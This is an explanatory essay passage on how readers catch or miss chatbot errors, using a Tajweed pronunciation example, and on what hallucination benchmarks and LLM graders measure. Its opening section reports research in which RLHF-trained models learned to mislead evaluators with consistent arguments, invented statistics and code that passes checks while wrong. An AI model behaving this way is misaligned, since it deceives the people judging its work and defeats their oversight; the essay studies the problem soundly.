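Readers can notice when an explanation contradicts itself, and this was once a fairly good way to catch a model's mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training on human preferences could take the clue away. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for such training.)

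The researchers trained small models for two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

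The training reward stood in for human approval. For the reading questions, it came from a model of people's judgements, either on similar questions or on general chatbot conversations. For programs, it depended on whether the code passed two simple tests, because the students mostly checked programs with simple tests of their own. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong output.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
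|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements on similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, preferences in general conversations | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks after training. In the first setting, the share of all answers that evaluators misjudged rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

Before training, a model's argument sometimes started by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, and evaluators caught the mistake. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The programs written by the trained model were harder to read and more likely to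 pass the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. When those models were wrong, they misled people far less often. The imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore seems to have caused the problem.

These models had only 7 billion parameters, and developers' methods have changed since 2024, so the percentages don't apply to current chatbots. The evaluators also had only three minutes, which was too short to read a whole passage of about 5,000 tokens, while a learner can spend as long as they like on an answer about *dunyā*. But the evaluators had a text containing the right answer, whereas someone reading a chatbot's explanation often has nothing to compare it with. Checking the explanation of *duyyā* for contradictions would not help either, because it has none.

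### Readers with some training

People who have studied a subject do much better. Deutsch and Oca showed 38 engineering students, who had all taken or were taking a relevant course, four solutions by GPT-5.1 to basic physics problems, two right and two wrong. The students accepted only 7.9% of the wrong solutions and rejected 21.1% of the right ones. Overall, 130 of their 152 judgements were correct.

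When Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 each problem 100 times, it chose the same wrong option for each of these two in most runs. A user who asked again would probably have got the same wrong answer, but about nine in ten students recognised the mistake.

This is encouraging, but these students were not lay users. They were more like reciters who have studied the vowelless n in class, including its four exception words. The students also knew they were looking for mistakes, which may be why they rejected so many correct solutions.

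Students who used AI more often tended to make worse judgements (a rank correlation of −0.36). Heavy use might make people less critical, or weaker students might use AI more. With 38 people and four questions, the study cannot separate these explanations.

### Searching without knowing the field

Looking up the answer can do little to make up for a lack of training in a difficult field. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes results from GPQA, a test of 448 four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, though they spent more than 30 minutes on average and had unrestricted access to the web. Experts who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that they later recognised as flawed.

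Someone who only guessed would get about 25% of the questions right. If people guessed whenever they didn't know, the outsiders knew or found the answer to about 12% of the questions, since (0.34 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.12. The same calculation gives 53% for the experts.

GPQA uses questions designed to be hard to answer by searching, so it is close to a worst case for non-experts. The rule about *dunyā* is far easier to find, at least for a learner who searches for the word and not just for the list of merging letters. GPQA is a better guide to questions about mixed readings and routes, where a learner may find several correct pages but be unable to tell which one applies.

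### Losing the option of "I don't know"

A learner who realises that they don't know how to pronounce *qinwān* may decide to wait for a lesson, but the option of an instant answer from a chatbot makes this less likely.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this with 3,132 people in five experiments. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in writing so that the model giving advice, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

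In the first experiment, people without access to the model declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

Participants were less accurate but much more confident when they had access to the model. In the experiment that measured both, people working alone got 28% of the questions right and rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100. Those with access to the model got 10% right and rated their confidence at 76.

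Some participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one. This is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for models, with a penalty of one point. It helped a little when the model was available, as accuracy rose from 10% to 17% and people asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. They still declined to answer only 2% of the time. When another experiment reminded people of the money before each question, they declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people working alone.

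The advice was wrong by design, so the fall in accuracy does not show what happens with an ordinary chatbot. Newer models, such as GPT-5.5, often got all but the hardest of these questions right. But participants could not tell how unreliable this model was, and a learner asking a chatbot about an obscure exception cannot tell how unreliable it is either.

### The feeling of understanding

People often believe they understand how something works until they try to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. In *The Illusion of Knowledge*, El Ganadi (2026) connects this illusion to language models and to errors in Islamic studies, where a fluent answer can make readers think they have learned something reliable.

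Trying to explain a subject normally exposes gaps in a person's understanding. This might not happen after someone reads a chatbot's answer, because they can repeat its explanation. Someone who has read the wrong answer about *dunyā* can give the next letter, the word *yarmalūn* and the length of the hum without hesitating. It would be better to ask them why printed copies mark the n of *dunyā* with the sign for a clear n, which the wrong explanation cannot account for. The original idea concerned people's understanding of complex causal systems, so applying it to pronunciation rules is an inference.

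A related habit is *Gell-Mann amnesia*, an informal observation and not a tested psychological law. The novelist Michael Crichton described reading a newspaper article on a subject he knew well, finding it full of mistakes, and then turning the page and trusting the article on the next subject. He named the effect after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it.

A doctor who catches a chatbot in a medical error may likewise believe what it writes about recitation an hour later. How much the error should count against the recitation answer depends on how similar the two tasks are. The essay *Gell-Mann checks* argues that an error in one subject is evidence about another only if the source handles both in the same way. Chatbots do so only partly. In the tests by Abdelaal and colleagues, for instance, DeepSeek v3.2 almost always knew how many verses a chapter had but usually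 failed to match a verse number to its text. The medical error is therefore a reason to check the answer about Tajweed, but not to assume it is wrong. A correct medical answer would not show that the chatbot knows the rules of recitation either.

### Errors that lay users do catch

People without training do notice some mistakes. In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants reported encountering hallucinations. More than half of these said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content. Others mentioned contradictions or claims that conflicted with common sense. Another 14% weren't sure whether they had encountered one, and one of them pointed out that they might have done so without noticing. Participants could report only the errors they caught, so the survey cannot measure the share they missed.

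Non-experts can spot some errors. El Ganadi studied a project that used language models to help catalogue Arabic-script books at a library in Palermo. The models' mistakes included subject headings in unrelated languages and invented hadith. Someone who knows nothing about Islam could spot a heading in the wrong language, but recognising a false hadith takes training or a reliable collection to search. Checking a second source helps most when the answer includes something specific to look up, as when ChatGPT-4o cited the wrong verse about lying.

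Partial knowledge also helps people detect errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 reasoning questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first two experiments, the first conversation was about a question on which the student felt confident. When the model disagreed with the students, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. The students could evidently detect some bad arguments, though they still accepted most of them. On questions where they had little confidence, the model was no more persuasive when it was right.

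#### Learning from mistakes

Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to distrust an assistant that keeps making mistakes. In one experiment, 128 students never found out whether their answers were right. On the fifth question, an assistant that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row persuaded 89% of them, compared with 90% for one that had been right every time.

Another experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder. The fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly and with the most confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it persuaded students in conversation.

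| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students never saw the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

Students learned to distrust the bad assistant from seeing the correct answers. When they didn't see the answers, the assistant's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Other students saw only the assistant's answer in one line, with no argument. Across all conditions, this persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

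An ordinary chatbot has no instructions to defend wrong answers and is rarely wrong five times in a row, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday use. Feedback is more relevant. A programmer who follows bad advice may soon see the program crash, but a learner who says *qiwwān* while practising alone hears nothing wrong. Unless a teacher corrects the mistake, the learner has no reason to trust the chatbot less next time.

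### When the doubting user is wrong

Distrusting every answer doesn't solve the problem either. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants saw the model's answer before choosing their own, and they went along with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, slightly less often than the model, which was right on 39% of those questions.

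Experts can also mistake a correct answer for an error, as Khoirina did when correcting ChatGPT's accurate translation of the phrase about lying. Partial knowledge can be enough to cause this mistake. In 1880, the American diplomat James Angell helped negotiate two treaties with China. The famous one concerns immigration, and the other bans the opium trade between the two countries. Someone who has read only the first could easily accuse a chatbot of inventing a ban on opium in an "Angell treaty".

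The same can happen with *dunyā*. Suppose a chatbot correctly says that the n stays clear, but the learner has memorised the six letters of merging and not the exception. The learner knows that y is one of the six, concludes that the chatbot is wrong and pronounces the word *duyyā*.

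## What hallucination scores measure and miss

A learner who cannot judge an answer about *qinwān* may be misled by choosing a chatbot for its low published hallucination rate. Testers calculate this rate in several ways, and the same set of answers can give a rate of 22% or 70%. The test questions may also include nothing from a field as narrow as Tajweed.

### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose domains where precise facts are needed and AI use is growing. These domains account for 44% of US wages. The launch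 announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), mentions 89 narrower subjects, including taxation and Python data libraries.

A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed unsuitable ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about the date of the last change to a software manual because the answer depends on one document rather than on knowledge of the subject. Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from several companies to make sure the final set was hard enough.

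The models answer without searching the web. The prompt asks for only the answer and says that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question asking for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If a model replies that it doesn't know but suggests two names, one of them right, the reply counts as not attempted.

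Some of the marking is strict. On a question about which version of a software library introduced a feature, the marking instructions treat "1.5" as incorrect because the full version number is 1.5.0. Few people would call that a hallucination, but it counts as one in the results.

In October 2026, the company released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions on 42 topics. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had already published and others that had become too easy, corrected some questions and added new ones. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

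### Several rates from the same answers

The test produces three main figures. Let c be the number of correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted. Then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and uses the same one-point penalty for errors as the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right.

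A different model leads on each measure in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 68% and a hallucination rate of 70%, which is close to Fable 5.1's result. Out of 100 questions, it gets 68 right. Of the other 32, it answers 70%, or about 22, wrongly, and the remaining 10 are abstentions or partial answers. If we set partial answers aside, the model attempted about 90 questions and got about a quarter of them wrong.

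That last figure, the selective risk, matters most to a user who has received an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. The questions the model declined don't affect that likelihood. The 70% does not mean that most of the model's answers are false.

By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon's published net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply an accuracy of about 59%. The table compares the two models on 100 questions, with rounded figures.

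| | Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Abstained or partly right | 10 | 37 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Selective risk, without partial answers | 24% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but when Gemini 4 Carbon does give an answer, it is much more likely to be right. If these results held for Tajweed, a learner with a weekly lesson would probably do better with Gemini 4 Carbon, because when it says "I don't know", the learner only has to wait and ask the teacher.

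Artificial Analysis also includes accuracy and the hallucination rate in its general ranking of models, with weights of 10% and 5% respectively. Wrong guesses can therefore lower a model's place in a prominent ranking as well as its score on a separate hallucination test, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues recommended.

### Why an accurate model can have a high rate

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator. A model that answers 99 questions correctly and one wrongly therefore has a rate of 100%, while one that answers a single question correctly and declines the other 99 has a rate of 0%. The first version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* at one point listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%. A model can have a low rate even if it knows very little, as long as it seldom answers when it lacks the knowledge.

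Learning more can even raise the rate. A model that gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but out of 30 such questions. Its rate rises to 67%, although users now get ten more right answers and no more wrong ones.

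Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the hallucination rate rose nine points, but the chance that an answer was wrong rose only about one point. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported hallucination rates of 63.6% for Fable 5 and 72.6% for Fable 5.1 on the first version of the test. Accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions answered wrongly, which rose from 22.0% to 23.8%. The selective risk, which is the share of attempted answers that were wrong, rose from about 25% to 26%.

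The opposite mistake is to trust a model because its hallucination rate is low. When Jackson and colleagues launched the test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5 had one of 81%. Their accuracies were 16% and 39%. Haiku declined far more questions, but the answers it gave were no more reliable, since its selective risk, the share of attempted answers that were wrong, was about 58%, compared with about 56% for GPT-5.

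A model that declined every question would get a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch. No model did this, and the model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

These percentages do not estimate how often the models are wrong in ordinary use. Artificial Analysis selects hard questions, and most models scored lower on version 1.1 because it removed the easy ones. The models also have no web search, which would help with many of the questions. On the other hand, the prompt encourages them to abstain.

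### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A test that requires only an answer cannot detect a bad explanation. For example, the correct answer to "Does the n in *dunyā* merge in Hafs?" is "No". A model would get full marks for that answer even if it would have given the false explanation that the n stays clear because the word is foreign.

Other tests score whole paragraphs by splitting them into short claims and checking each one against a reference. FActScore (2023), which Jackson and colleagues list among earlier tests, works this way. Its basic measure is

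factual precision = supported claims / all claims

The earlier wrong answer about *dunyā* contains five true claims: the n has no vowel, the next letter is y, y is one of the six merging letters, students remember these with *yarmalūn*, and y is one of the four that take a hum. It also contains three false claims: the n merges, the word is pronounced *duyyā*, and the reciter holds the doubled y for two counts. Its precision is therefore 5/8, or 63%. If a program treats the answer's last sentence, which contains all three false claims, as one claim, the precision rises to 5/6, or 83%.

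Neither score shows that the learner will pronounce the word wrongly. Only the false claims directly answer the question, but each counts the same as the remark about *yarmalūn*.

A false claim may also pass the check when it is separated from its paragraph. "The n merges into the y" is false of *dunyā*, but a program that sees only that sentence might compare it with the general rule in a manual and accept it. The claim about the two counts would pass in the same way. Only the pronunciation *duyyā* would then reveal the error, and a manual is unlikely to print a mispronunciation that the program could match it to.

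Now suppose the answer stops just before "therefore". Its five claims are all true, so its precision is 100%, but it would still lead a learner to merge the n. This method checks only the claims an answer makes, so it doesn't detect the missing condition.

Error rates per claim also look much lower than error rates per answer. According to the news site AIgazine, OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older model, found that 0.8% of its claims were incorrect but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. One would expect this gap when answers contain several claims. If each of ten claims has an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.992¹⁰, or about 8%. A reader comparing two models needs to know which kind of rate each developer used.

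### Rates that laboratories report

Some developers test their models on real conversations rather than artificial questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often a new response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to error, so the results don't show how often the models make errors in everyday use.

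The test also probably contains few narrow-field errors like *duyyā*, because a conversation enters it only if a user noticed a mistake. The check for any error could still find a mistake the user missed in a flagged conversation, if the grader recognised it.

Developers also differ in how they present wrong answers and abstentions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of test results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, covers a multilingual test built from Wikipedia articles that originally existed in only one language. The model answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%. If it answered the rest correctly, 27% of its attempted answers were wrong. The 12.1% figure is accurate, but it makes the answers look more reliable than they were.

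#### The changing figure for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, its launch post gave results for an "internal hallucination benchmark". *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) uses archived copies of the post to trace how the figures changed.

| Time (US Eastern) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
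| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most tests vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. The spokesperson also said that the company had made fixes so that the post would show its best estimates. This does not explain why the hallucination rates fell or why they went back up. Both models' rates moved together and returned to exactly their original values, which suggests that OpenAI replaced one set of results with another and then reversed the change.

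A revision alone is not evidence of manipulation. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. Chen wants companies to explain what changed when they revise a score. In this case, the revision affected both the headline figure and the comparison with Sol, as Astra's rate went from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth, then back to about a third.

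The larger problem is that outsiders can't tell what the figure measures. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out to Forlini that the system card gives barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions. The test may measure false claims the model makes about itself, such as claiming to have a tool it lacks, rather than ordinary factual errors. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the benchmark under "Alignment" and separately reports that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. The drop from 12.2% to 4.2% is also roughly threefold, so the two results could come from the same test.

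The Next Web (2026) reported simply that Astra's hallucination rate had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. Nothing OpenAI published supports taking this to mean that about one answer in 24 is false, or applying that figure to a question about recitation, though a reader could easily do both.

### Small fields disappear in the average

A single score combines many fields, and the large ones dominate it. If field k makes up a share w of the questions and has an error rate e, the overall error rate is

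error = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

A field with 0.1% of the weight and a 50% error rate contributes 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 percentage points to the overall error rate. Correcting every error in that field would reduce an overall rate of 4.2% to 4.15%. The unexplained change in Astra's published figure was 2.2 points, 44 times that reduction.

A low average error rate puts no useful limit on the error rate in a small field. A model with an overall rate of 4.2% could get every question in such a field wrong, since that would add only 0.1 points to the overall rate.

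Reporting each field separately helps. Artificial Analysis publishes results for its six domains, and these can differ considerably from the average. In the first version, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 led in business; and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

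However, this method is limited by the number of questions in each field. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, an average of about 71 per topic. If a model got half of 71 questions wrong, the 95% margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. A field with 0.1% of the questions would have three, which is too few to estimate an error rate reliably.

A field with no questions in the test has no effect on the score, and Tajweed is unlikely to feature in a test that chooses its domains partly for their economic importance. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that all the questions in the first version were in English and that many of the sources came from English-speaking countries, which may limit what the results show about other languages and cultures. Anyone who uses the score to judge an answer about *dunyā* assumes that accuracy in law or medicine carries over to recitation.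 The tests of Islamic knowledge give little reason to assume this, since some models did well on the Quran and much worse on Islamic law or hadith.

The same problem arises within Tajweed. If one of 100 test questions about the vowelless n concerns an exception word, a model that has never learned the exception can still score 99%. Basharat and Amin's program, which was wrong about *dunyā* every time, would have done well on such a test.

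A small share of questions can still involve many people. If users ask a chatbot a billion questions a day, 0.1% of them is a million. If the chatbot answers half of those incorrectly, it gives 500,000 wrong answers a day, which add only 0.05 percentage points to its overall error rate.

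## How to test a model in a field few people can grade

Published hallucination rates give almost no information about how often a chatbot gets Tajweed wrong, so measuring that requires a separate test. The design described here is an illustration, and nobody has run it.

### Fixing what counts as right

The organisers first choose a reading, a route and a manual that follows that route, for example Hafs by way of the *Shāṭibiyya*. Every question names the reading and route, because otherwise a model could lose marks for an answer that is correct in Khalaf's transmission.

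Gaben and colleagues took a similar precaution in their test of Islamic scholarship. Their questions name a book, author or school wherever scholars differ, and 32 of the open questions have a fixed list of acceptable answers. Such questions and answers are hard to get right the first time. Of the 112 questions that their experts corrected, 82 needed rewording and 78 needed a better reference answer.

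### Matched pairs

The questions come in pairs that keep the same two letters and change only whether a word ends between them.

| Letters | In one word | Across two words |
|---|---|---|
| n, y | *dunyā*: clear | *fa-man yaʿmal*: merges with a hum |
| n, w | *qinwān*: clear | *min waliyyin*: merges with a hum |
| n, t | *anta*: concealed | *min taḥtihā*: concealed |

A model passes a pair only if it gets both halves right. A model that always merges an n before y or w would answer half the questions in the first two rows correctly but pass neither pair. The third row catches a model that applies the exception too broadly, keeping every n inside a word clear.

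In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) used this method to test whether models notice that an answer cites an outdated internet standard. They paired each faulty answer with one that was identical except that it concerned an earlier date, when the standard was still in force. In a pilot, one model objected to almost every old citation regardless of the date, so it would have looked excellent if tested only on the faulty answers.

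### Three marks for each answer

In each question, the organisers ask the model how to pronounce the n, why, and how confident it is, from 0 to 100%. Asking for a percentage may make a model more cautious than usual, so they also ask each question in a learner's plain words and record whether the answer contains a hedge.

The pronunciation, the reason and the doubt get separate marks, as in these constructed answers about *dunyā*:

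| Answer | Pronunciation | Reason | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear, because the n and y are in one word." | Right | Right | None |
| "Clear, because the word is foreign." | Right | Wrong | None |
| "It merges, because y is a merging letter." | Wrong | Incomplete | None |
| "I think it merges, but ask a teacher." | Wrong | Missing | Hedged |

A single overall mark might give the second and third answers half credit each, though only the third would make a learner mispronounce the word.

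*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which models took a graduate economics exam, also uses separate marks. The grader records whether the final answer is correct, whether there is an explanation, whether the explanation follows a path equivalent to the worked solution, and whether it supports the final answer. The last mark would be useful here too, because a model could state the two-word condition correctly and still conclude *duyyā*.

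A model that wrongly merges the n in *dunyā* will probably also say that the reciter holds a hum for two counts, which follows from the first error. German examination law forbids examiners from penalising such a follow-on error separately, as Nagl (2026) explains in *SoK*, a survey of ways to grade written legal answers. The organisers could adopt the same rule and count the two errors as one.

### Two teachers

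Two teachers then grade every answer. Each holds a certificate in the chosen reading, and Al-Kharusi and colleagues say this certificate authorises its holder to certify others. The teachers work separately and do not know which model wrote each answer. Nagl cites research showing that graders shift their marks towards one they have already seen, and that they give higher grades to answers that are longer or use more legal jargon.

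The share of answers on which the teachers agree can be misleading. If nearly all the answers are right, two people who mark everything "right" without reading it will agree nearly all the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each teacher uses each mark. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

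In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), two experts reviewed a model's grading of answers about shipping dangerous goods. They gave the same verdict on the quality of its explanations 66% of the time, but they would have agreed 61% of the time by chance, so kappa was (0.66 − 0.6124) / (1 − 0.6124) ≈ 0.12. Kappa was 0.79 for their verdicts on whether its scores were valid. The Tajweed teachers may likewise agree more about pronunciations than about reasons, so each mark needs its own kappa.

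Experts can disagree widely when they have no detailed marking scheme. Nagl describes a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each script. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average.

#### An omitted exception

Examiners can disagree widely when a marking scheme does not cover answers that leave out a condition. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners graded the same 15 Thai bar exam answers with the official regulation and a model answer to refer to. They mostly agreed on two of the three questions. On the third, some candidates reached the right result without naming the exception that decided the case. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the other gave them 1 or 2.

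The same dispute could arise over an answer that says the n of *dunyā* stays clear but doesn't mention that the letters are in one word. The organisers should decide beforehand how to mark it. If they mark the pronunciation and the reason separately, they can mark the pronunciation as right and the reason as incomplete.

#### Disagreements that are not errors

Answers that are correct in another reading or route need separate categories, as do those about details on which scholars differ, such as whether the lips close fully when n becomes m. In *What Counts as a Mistake?*, a study of transcripts from a Quran memorisation app, Al Mdfaa, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2026) similarly labelled accepted spellings, repetitions and corrected slips separately from mistakes. Without these labels, 73 of the 162 differences and opening phrases they marked would have counted as mistakes.

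The teachers can discuss their disagreements after grading, though discussion may not settle them. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. Their agreement with researchers outside the pair was 53% before discussion and 49% after. It was clearly above chance only for revised judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, where it was 68%. The organisers should therefore keep the original marks and report agreement before and after discussion.

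### How many questions

Suppose a model answers n independent questions without a mistake. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model makes no errors on n = 300 questions, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true error rate is p = 0.0099, or about 1%. With no errors, this limit is approximately 3/n. One error in 300 raises it to about 1.6%.

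The questions must be independent, but the two questions in a matched pair are not. If the organisers count pairs, 300 questions make only 150 pairs, and a perfect result puts the failure rate below about 2%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 pairs, or 600 questions. Rewording questions does not help much. Asking 30 questions in ten ways each also makes 300, but if a model that knows an answer gets every wording right, the sample is effectively 30 and the limit is about 10%.

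The result also applies only to the kind of question in the sample, so a perfect score on 300 ordinary phrases is little evidence of how the model handles the four exception words. The organisers can test all four in several wordings and report those results separately.

Grading takes the most time. If ten models each answer 600 questions, each teacher has 6,000 answers to grade, which takes 200 hours at two minutes per answer.

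### Using a language model as the grader

To save experts' time, researchers often have another language model do the grading, but the grader may make the same mistake as the model it grades. If it wrongly merges the n of *dunyā* into the y, it will pass models that give *duyyā* and fail those that give the right pronunciation.

Using several graders helps only if their mistakes differ. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging graders' scores cannot remove an error they share. It also cites evidence that graders without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

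Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 medical studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*. In the 13 whose agreement rates they compared, model graders matched experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. The rate depends heavily on what counts as agreement. One grader agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with people about ordinary medical concepts (a kappa of 0.78) but poorly about altered ones (0.24). The poor agreement on altered concepts is a concern for matched pairs, which depend on small alterations.

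Li and colleagues also report that graders sometimes reward fluent writing despite factual errors and treat an assertive tone as a sign of credibility. A lay user can make the same mistakes.

A model that grades human answers well may be worse at grading answers from other models. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, a model grader gave almost the same average marks as human reviewers. But its judgments of whether the result was correct had a correlation with theirs of 0.76 for solutions written by people and 0.62 for solutions written by models. Tests of a grader should therefore use answers from chatbots.

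#### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

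The human figure is also an estimate, because Baig and colleagues often had no second researcher who had scored both proposals, so they combined scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where a second researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

The study shows that a model can be highly capable in other work and still be a poor substitute for an expert's judgement. It does not show how well a model would grade Tajweed, because the pronunciation of *dunyā* is in the manuals, whereas judging a proposal means predicting which research will be worth doing, which can't be looked up.

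### Giving the grader an answer key

A grader with a good answer key only has to compare two texts. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) used a model to grade short answers against the correct ones. The model agreed with a human annotator 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of question.

Longer answers are harder to grade, but an answer key still helps. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, a model grader agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. It rejected an answer the raters accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted one they rejected in 0.9%. The grader marked 62.1% of the tested model's answers correct, while the raters marked 72% correct. The two raters did not need specialised legal training because they had the official answers and the relevant laws, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.88.

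The best argument for model graders in a small field is that teachers only have to write the answer key once, and a program or a lay person can then use it to grade thousands of answers.

#### When the grader overrules the key

A model grader may still ignore the key if its own answer would differ. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct reference answers with false ones and telling models to grade by the reference. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

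Those keys were deliberately wrong, and some were absurd. But a correct key can also conflict with a grader's belief, for example if the grader thinks the n of *dunyā* merges. The organisers can check for this by mixing in prepared answers, including one that confidently gives *duyyā*, and seeing how the grader marks them.

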